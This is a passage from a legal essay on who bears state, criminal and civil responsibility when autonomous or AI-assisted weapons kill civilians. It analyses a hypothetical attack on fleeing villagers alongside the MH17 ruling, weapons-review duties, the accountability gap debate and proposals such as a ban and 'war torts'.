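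This is hard to reconcile with New Zealand's manual if an honest belief alone is enough. It does not contradict Gaeta's position, and it is compatible with Pacholska's because the crew had not verified the target. The court did not have to decide the case of a careful but mistaken attacker, so the judgment would not settle Variant I.

The ruling bears more directly on Variant II. Alpha's gun could not distinguish an assault from an escape, just as the launcher could not distinguish an airliner from a bomber, and Alpha let it fire without any other check. The court also found that Russia had separately breached the right to life by deciding to deploy the launcher under airspace that civil flights were still using, without warning Ukraine or closing the airspace. A claimant could make a similar argument about a gun placed beside fields that refugees were likely to cross, but would have to allow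 for the court's reliance on the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not bind every state.

### Malfunction and force majeure

Alpha might argue instead that the weapon malfunctioned. The United States has told the Geneva group that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL [international humanitarian law] as such". According to Bo and colleagues, Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, "including due to malfunction or other undesired or unexpected outcomes". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Switzerland was speaking of acts that are already unlawful, and the American qualifier "as such" leaves open that a malfunction somebody should have prevented could still involve a violation.

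If the attack breached the law, Alpha could still plead force majeure under Article 23 of the Articles on State Responsibility. It would have to show that an irresistible force, or an unforeseen event beyond its control, had made it materially impossible to comply. The plea would fail if Alpha's conduct had caused the situation, alone or with other causes, or if Alpha had assumed the risk.

Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, but she distinguishes this from a design failure, for which a state may be responsible. A lightning strike that closed the gun's firing circuit might meet the conditions for force majeure. A classifier that mistakes farm tools for rifles probably would not, because Alpha selected it, set its limits and switched it on. If tests had revealed an error rate, Alpha had also arguably accepted the risk. Gaeta doubts that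 states could easily meet the conditions for unintended engagements. In the villagers case, the plea would fail at the outset because the gun operated as programmed.

Software makes the line between an accident and a design failure harder to draw. Bo and colleagues cite the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable over a long enough period. An army that accepts this theory cannot easily call such an accident unforeseen, even if nobody could have predicted when it would happen. Paul Scharre, an analyst whom Gaeta cites, adds that a flaw in one system is likely to exist in every copy, so after a first wrongful engagement Alpha could hardly call a second one unforeseen.

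States also have an incentive to classify errors in their own favor. United Nations experts on Yemen reported in 2021 that the Saudi-led coalition's investigators had frequently blamed "technical error" for civilian losses, but the coalition had apparently not changed its procedures. Pacholska cites this as a warning against treating every failure of military AI as technical. She leaves open whether false intelligence from an AI system is a technical error or a mistake of fact, and whether the distinction matters.

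### Breaches before any attack

Alpha may have broken the law before the engagement by failing to review the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A state that puts a weapon into service without this review is in breach even if the weapon never fires, because responsibility does not generally require damage.

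Boutin bases a broader duty, which she calls compliance-by-design, on this article and on the obligation to respect and ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. Under it, a state must build its legal obligations into a system throughout development, training and testing. If engineers find that a system cannot comply, the state must stop the project or redesign the system so that people are sufficiently involved. A state that buys a system must ask the seller how it works and test it. Boutin rules out "wilful blindness" as an excuse, and commercial secrecy does not remove the duty.

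This gives the villagers' families a legal argument that does not depend on the dispute about mistakes. Competent reviewers of a gun that treats ignoring warnings and avoiding roads as signs of hostility would ask who besides attackers behaves that way. If nobody at Alpha asked, or if testers used only soldiers posing as attackers, the families' state could allege a breach in the review even if a tribunal excused the commander.

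The route has limits. Article 36 binds only parties to the protocol, which the United States, for example, has not ratified. States have few if any agreed standards for conducting a review, and it is unclear how much a system must change before it needs another review, a problem that matters most for weapons that keep learning after they enter service. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that misidentifies its target five per cent of the time is indiscriminate, and find no general answer. Much of Boutin's wider duty is a duty of diligence, so Alpha could defend itself by showing that it had made reasonable efforts. A claimant seeking compensation for the deaths would also have to show that the missing review caused them.

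### What an investigator needs

Most of these arguments depend on records that Alpha holds. The system's logs could show what the sensors detected, which criteria the villagers met and how long the warnings lasted. Test records could show whether engineers knew that the gun classified fleeing people as attackers. The rules of engagement would show whether Alpha required a human check that its soldiers skipped. Radio traffic and intelligence reports could establish whether the commander knew about the fighting in the village.

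Autonomous weapons could make part of this work easier because, unlike rifles, they can record why they were fired. Bo and colleagues suggest that digital logs and auditing could help investigators trace conduct to particular people. But a log may show that a machine-learning model classified a group as hostile without showing why. Gaeta describes this opacity as a second "black box". The first exists because states have no precise international duty to disclose how they conduct military operations. The missing explanation does less damage to a claim on the objective reading, because the claimant needs to show only that the attack targeted civilians. On the intent reading, the claimant must also use the opponent's files to challenge whether a belief was reasonable.

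A state can obstruct an inquiry without relying on software, as Russia did with the joint international investigation into MH17. FlightGlobal reports that the European Court of Human Rights described Russia's own inquiries as "piecemeal" and found that they had produced information that was "at best, inaccurate and, at worst, a complete fabrication". The court treated the inadequate inquiries as a separate violation of the Convention. Elsewhere in the judgment, it drew inferences from the limited access given to independent monitors. If a tribunal did the same with missing logs, states would gain less by withholding them.

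### What the state owes, and who can claim

A responsible state must stop the wrongful act if it is continuing, offer assurances and guarantees of non-repetition if the circumstances require them, and make full reparation for the injury. Reparation for deaths usually means compensation, and it may include an acknowledgement or apology. For an autonomous weapon, the duties to stop and not to repeat the act may matter as much as compensation. If guns at twenty bases use the same criteria, Alpha may have to suspend or rewrite those criteria at every base.

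States, not victims, invoke responsibility under the Articles. Article 42 gives this right to an injured state, which includes a state specially affected by the breach of an obligation owed to many states. The villagers' home state would qualify. A state far from the fighting can also be specially affected. Of the 298 people killed on flight MH17, for example, 196 were Dutch nationals, according to *European Court of Human Rights* (2025), the Government of the Netherlands' statement on the MH17 ruling.

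Under Article 48, other states may also act if the obligation protects a collective interest of a group they belong to, or is owed to the international community as a whole. They can demand that Alpha stop and compensate the victims, but they cannot claim compensation for themselves. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures" to obtain these results. The International Law Commission left open whether these include countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to another state's breach.

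### Why victims often receive nothing

A claimant with the right to invoke responsibility may still have no court to hear the claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights accepts applications from individuals, but its jurisdiction over attacks abroad is limited. The legal forum Just Security recounts that in its 2001 *Banković* decision, the court refused to hear a case about NATO's bombing of Belgrade because the NATO states did not control the city. The missile that hit MH17 came from occupied territory, where control was easier to establish. If Alpha belonged to the European Convention, the families would have to argue over whether Alpha controlled the fields around its base or merely fired into them.

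The families could sue in the courts of their own country, but state immunity would probably stop them. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing civil claims over crimes committed by German forces during the Second World War. The court found that the gravity of the crimes did not remove the immunity. A state does not have the same immunity in its own courts, but its domestic law may still bar claims arising from combat.

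A state may also leave a judgment unpaid. Before the MH17 ruling, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russia would not abide by it and considered the court's decisions "null and void", the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

States sometimes pay victims without admitting responsibility. The United States made what its military calls condolence payments after its 2015 air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which its forces had mistaken for a building under Taliban control. Some scholars argue that such payments show that states do not regard honest mistakes as violations. Pacholska rejects this inference because many people consider the Kunduz strike an obvious violation, and the United States still paid without admitting responsibility. Alpha could make similar payments to the villagers' families without disclosing its logs or changing the gun's criteria.

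## Holding individuals responsible and the accountability gap argument

Whatever Alpha pays, the villagers' families may want the people behind the shooting to stand trial. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes the best-known argument that nobody could be convicted. It is about weapons that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control", a description that fits the gun in Variant II but not the one in Variant I.

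The accountability gap argument is about the responsibility of individuals rather than states. Human Rights Watch accepts that a claimant could "relatively easily" hold the user state responsible, and that this may change how the state behaves. It considers this insufficient because punishing an individual deters that person and others, and publicly recognises that someone wronged the victim. Naming the offender also spares a whole population from collective blame, which can lead to revenge. It adds that states have a legal duty to prosecute grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. But that duty arises only if someone has committed a grave breach, which requires wilful conduct. If the villagers died through an honest mistake, Alpha can decline to prosecute anyone without violating the duty.

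### Who carries out the attack

Human Rights Watch argues that a robot could perform the forbidden act of a war crime but could not have the guilty state of mind. International courts also try only human beings, and punishment would mean nothing to a machine. The organisation sees this accountability gap as new because, until now, the target has always been selected and engaged by a human being, whom a court could try.

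Gaeta argues that in criminal law, as in state responsibility, the attacker is whoever uses the weapon. The Elements of Crimes, which guide the International Criminal Court, separate the act of directing an attack from the circumstance that its object was civilian. If the weapon fails and hits civilians, that circumstance is present and the act is still the user's, as it would be with a stray missile. This leaves open whether the user had the state of mind the crime requires.

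Marta Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) still lists as an open question who launches an attack when an autonomous weapon system (AWS) plays a part. Gaeta's answer is persuasive for a person who activates the weapon, but it is harder to apply to an operator who only supervises. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes a hypothetical weapon that is programmed to attack military targets such as tanks but attacks a bus full of civilians, while its operator fails to suspend the attack. According to Bo and colleagues, lawyers have not settled whether such a failure amounts to committing a war crime. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so, but the negotiators of the Rome Statute,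 which created the International Criminal Court, could not agree on a general rule about omissions. This uncertainty will matter more if, as Bo expects, people's role in targeting shrinks to supervision.

### What the attacker must have known

Human Rights Watch argues that a person who deploys an autonomous weapon would be directly responsible only if they intended to commit a crime. Courts have set the standard at different levels.

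The Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless it provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, traces how the International Criminal Court has read those words. In a 2007 decision in the Lubanga case, its judges accepted that a suspect could be guilty if he knew of a risk and reconciled himself to it. Two years later, in the Bemba case, another chamber rejected this reading and required "virtual certainty", which is now the Court's leading view. Strictly, that test applies to consequences. The crime of attacking civilians does not require anyone to die, and the target's civilian status is a circumstance, of which the attacker must be aware. A commander who merely suspects that there may be civilians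 in the line of fire does not meet either test.

The Yugoslavia tribunal was less demanding, because it applied the protocol's word "wilfully" and read it as covering recklessness but not negligence. A negligent person, unlike a reckless one, fails to foresee a harm he should have foreseen. Gaeta notes that in the case of Stanislav Galić the tribunal found it enough that the attacker "should have been aware" that his target was civilian, which is close to negligence. The protocol is stricter in another respect, because it treats an unlawful attack as a grave breach only if the attack causes death or serious injury.

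A commander who knowingly runs a serious risk of hitting civilians may therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the Court's. Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) argues that the Rome Statute would better capture such conduct if judges read "intentionally" to include *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law concept that covers a person who foresees a harm and accepts it. Otherwise, as she points out in a passage Gaeta quotes, most indiscriminate attacks are not crimes under the Statute.

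But Bo does not think the lower standard would close the gap. She finds that even *dolus eventualis* would be missing in most situations where people and machines select targets together, because the machine changes what people perceive. An operator who trusts the software too much, or whose screen does not show how uncertain the software's output is, may never notice the risk, in which case he cannot be said to have accepted it.

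Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo replied in 2025, objects that war already has an accountability gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no crime if it turns out to be civilian. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen the gap, and he expects them to narrow it by making fewer mistakes. Bo agrees that the gap exists but does not accept that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can compare the error rates of humans and autonomous weapons, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and a weapon's accuracy in tests may not carry over to a new battlefield.

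Heller's prediction about accuracy is unproven, but his legal point exposes a weakness in the 2015 argument. Human Rights Watch compares the robot with a soldier who commits a crime and can be convicted even if his commander knew nothing. But a robot has no intentions, so when it selects the wrong target, the error is closer to a soldier's mistake, for which usually nobody is convicted either. In *War torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) accepts that these weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without any person acting intentionally or recklessly. She concludes that no one can or should be held criminally liable in such cases.

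### An invented example: the 2% weapon

Suppose a weapon picks a wrong target in 2% of engagements (an invented figure) and every wrong target is a civilian. The commander has read this in a test report and uses the weapon anyway.

Each use carries a 2% risk of a wrong target. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong target is about 64% over fifty uses (1 − 0.98^50) and passes 99% after 228.

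In any single attack, the commander did not know that he was attacking civilians and had good reason to think he was not. A court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt would ask whether he was justified in taking a 2% risk. The answer would depend on what he was attacking, who was nearby and whether he had a safer weapon. The court would have no agreed error rate to guide it.

The risk of hitting a wrong target accumulates over the campaign. After fifty uses, at least one wrong target is more likely than not, though far from virtually certain. After 228, the commander can be practically sure that he will hit civilians at some point, but he does not know in which attack. The Rome Statute's offence is directing an attack against civilians, so a prosecutor would normally have to identify a particular attack, and the risk in that attack is still 2%. If the cumulative risk were enough,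 almost any long air campaign would be criminal because, as Heller observes, a normally reliable missile is likely to malfunction and kill civilians at some point in a protracted war. The cumulative risk would count more heavily against a general who approved all 228 uses in one order, but he too would not have known of any particular attack on civilians.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but copies of the same software share their faults. Suppose the weapon chooses wrong targets only in one setting out of fifty, such as farmland where people carry tools at night, and always does so there. If the commander uses it fifty times in a single setting, the chance of any wrong target is only 2%, but if one target is wrong, all fifty are.

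If errors are independent, the next use after an error still carries a 2% risk. If they come from a shared fault and the commander understands it, he knows that another attack in the same conditions will almost certainly hit civilians. Ordering it would bring him close to meeting the International Criminal Court's standard. Prosecutors would have a much better case over a second shooting than over the first, provided they could prove that somebody told the commander what had gone wrong.

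### The weapon as a subordinate

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. It looks promising because the superior need not have intended the crime. Human Rights Watch sets out four obstacles to using it when the subordinate is a weapon:

- The weapon cannot commit a crime, because it has no guilty state of mind.
- The commander may have no reason to expect the unlawful attack.
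- He cannot punish a machine, and it may act too fast for him to stop it.
- He may lack effective control, for instance when communications fail.

Without a crime, the charge fails. Bo and colleagues report a view that commanders relate to autonomous weapons much as they do to soldiers, but courts could apply it only by treating a machine as an offender. That would be hard to reconcile with the 2019 Guiding Principles, which also warn against anthropomorphising these weapons.

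Human Rights Watch sets the knowledge requirement for command responsibility too high. It states that commanders cannot be liable for negligently failing to find something out unless they have already received alarming information, but the Rome Statute also covers a military commander who "should have known" of the crimes. Human Rights Watch usefully asks whether one robot's unlawful act puts a commander on notice about every robot of the same model. If a shared software fault caused the act, it should, at least for similar conditions.

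Command responsibility still applies when a human subordinate uses the weapon criminally. If one of Alpha's sergeants deliberately sent an autonomous weapon into a market and the commander ignored it, the commander could be liable. When the weapon itself errs, a prosecutor has two theories, and neither is satisfactory. The prosecutor could treat the weapon as a tool and the commander as the attacker, but would then have to prove that the commander had the state of mind the crime requires. Treating the weapon as a subordinate would lower the standard of knowledge, but a weapon cannot commit a crime for which the commander could be held responsible.

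### Programmers and manufacturers

The engineers may have understood the gun's weaknesses better than anyone on the base. Human Rights Watch thinks it would usually be unreasonable to punish them, since they might neither intend nor foresee the unlawful attack. Gaeta adds that there is a legal obstacle, because war crimes must be connected to an armed conflict and programmers usually work in peacetime, on weapons not meant for any particular war.

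Bo, whom Gaeta cites, disagrees. Programmers partly decide how a weapon will apply humanitarian law and respond to its surroundings, and she thinks this gives them a form of control that continues while soldiers use it. They could then be responsible if they were able to understand and foresee the risk of a crime. Gaeta's objection is strong for an engineer who finished work years before the war, but much weaker for one who rewrote the gun's criteria while Alpha was fighting Beta. People who assist a crime, including by providing the means, can also be punished under the Rome Statute, but only if there is a crime to assist. Gaeta also suggests treating the duty to review new weapons as binding on the individuals involved, so that a serious failure could make them criminally responsible. She calls this a hypothesis that still needs to be explored.

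In a civil suit, the families would not have to prove a crime. Human Rights Watch examines this option mainly under US law, reasoning that victims who fail in such a plaintiff-friendly system are unlikely to succeed elsewhere. The US government has waived some of its immunity from suit, but not for policy choices, combat activities or claims arising abroad. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the combat exception barred a suit by the passengers' heirs and also protected the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon. Military contractors have a further defence if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company did not conceal a known danger.

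Even without immunity, the families would struggle to prove a defect. Because some civilian deaths are lawful, a death does not show that a weapon failed to work as designed. To challenge the design, the families would need experts to describe a safer alternative, and there may be no comparable weapon. These difficulties are serious, but they arise under one country's law and do not show that civil claims would fail everywhere. Human Rights Watch itself cites a British ruling that let the families of soldiers killed in Iraq sue their government for negligence, although the judges kept an immunity for high-level policy and for decisions made in the heat of battle.

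### The commander in the villagers case

In Variant I, Alpha's commander ordered the attack, so he performed the act. He believed that the villagers were attackers, as his sentries had told him, so he lacked the intent and knowledge that the Rome Statute requires. He was probably not reckless either, since he asked for a check and relied on it. A prosecutor would have to show that he had a reason to doubt the sentries, such as a report that Beta was attacking the village. Command responsibility does not apply, because the sentries made an honest mistake and committed no crime.

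Variant II is worse for him because this time nobody checked the target. On Gaeta's account he still carried out the attack by using the gun. A court could treat the missing check as evidence of his state of mind, but the International Criminal Court would still acquit him unless he knew that the people in the field were civilians, and their deaths would not prove that he knew. *The Conduct of Hostilities Attack Effects and Criminal Accountability* makes the general point that lawfulness depends on the attacker's judgement in the circumstances at the time of the decision.

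Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, the commander could be convicted if he knew that villagers were fleeing towards the base and that the gun could not distinguish them from attackers, because he would then have foreseen the danger and let the gun fire anyway. If he knew neither, he was at most negligent. Bo and colleagues note that some states criminalise certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others would treat his failure as a disciplinary or administrative matter.

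### Proposed remedies

Human Rights Watch proposes banning fully autonomous weapons, so that the question of who is responsible for them never arises. It considers regulation too weak because armed forces that own the weapons will be tempted to use them outside the permitted circumstances. It cites cluster munitions as a precedent. Supporters argued that these could be used lawfully in an unpopulated desert, but even generally responsible armies used them in populated areas. In Geneva in 2026, the organisation was still pressing for human control.

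A ban would prevent Variant II but not Variant I, and nobody is likely to be convicted in either. Bo cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets. According to one source, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Because a person approves each attack, a ban on weapons without human control might not cover such a system. Bo thinks the potential for error is even greater in these conditions than with autonomous weapons.

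Criminalising reckless attacks would cover some of these cases. Judges at the International Criminal Court could return to the broader reading of 2007, or states could adopt the standard in their own law. The main objection is Bo's own finding that most operators would not have noticed the risk. Courts might also convict the wrong person. Bo cites research showing that aviation accident investigators kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A recklessness offence could similarly lead courts to blame Alpha's commander and overlook the officials who bought the gun.

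Bo and colleagues want states to specify who must do what, when and where in developing and using these weapons, and what each person must know. This would make both recklessness and negligence easier to prove. If the manual for Alpha's gun prohibited its use near refugees, a commander who ignored the manual would struggle to plead ignorance. But clearer duties do not create new crimes, and a detailed division of labour may help everyone show that they did their part. Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, whom Bo quotes, describe this happening in existing air strikes. The targeting staff blame the commander's demands, the commander blames the intelligence, and all of them can persuade themselves that they are not at fault.

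Crootof proposes making states pay for "war torts", serious violations of humanitarian law, because she thinks criminal law cannot address violations that nobody committed willfully. Human Rights Watch had already rejected a similar no-fault compensation scheme. It doubted that many governments would agree to one, and objected that such schemes exist to support risky products that benefit society, such as vaccines. It also argued that compensation does not condemn wrongdoers or deter future violations. The point about deterrence is doubtful, since a state that pays for every error has a reason to buy better weapons, though a rich state might accept the cost.

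A more basic difficulty is that states already owe reparation for their violations, but victims usually have no court that can order it. War torts would therefore need a forum as well as a rule. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) later broadened the idea to cover unintended, lawful harm, for which no one is currently liable. In Variant I, where Alpha may have broken no rule, the villagers' families could then claim compensation without proving that the commander, the sentries or the engineers had done anything wrong. However, governments that resist paying for unlawful attacks have even less reason to accept liability for lawful ones.
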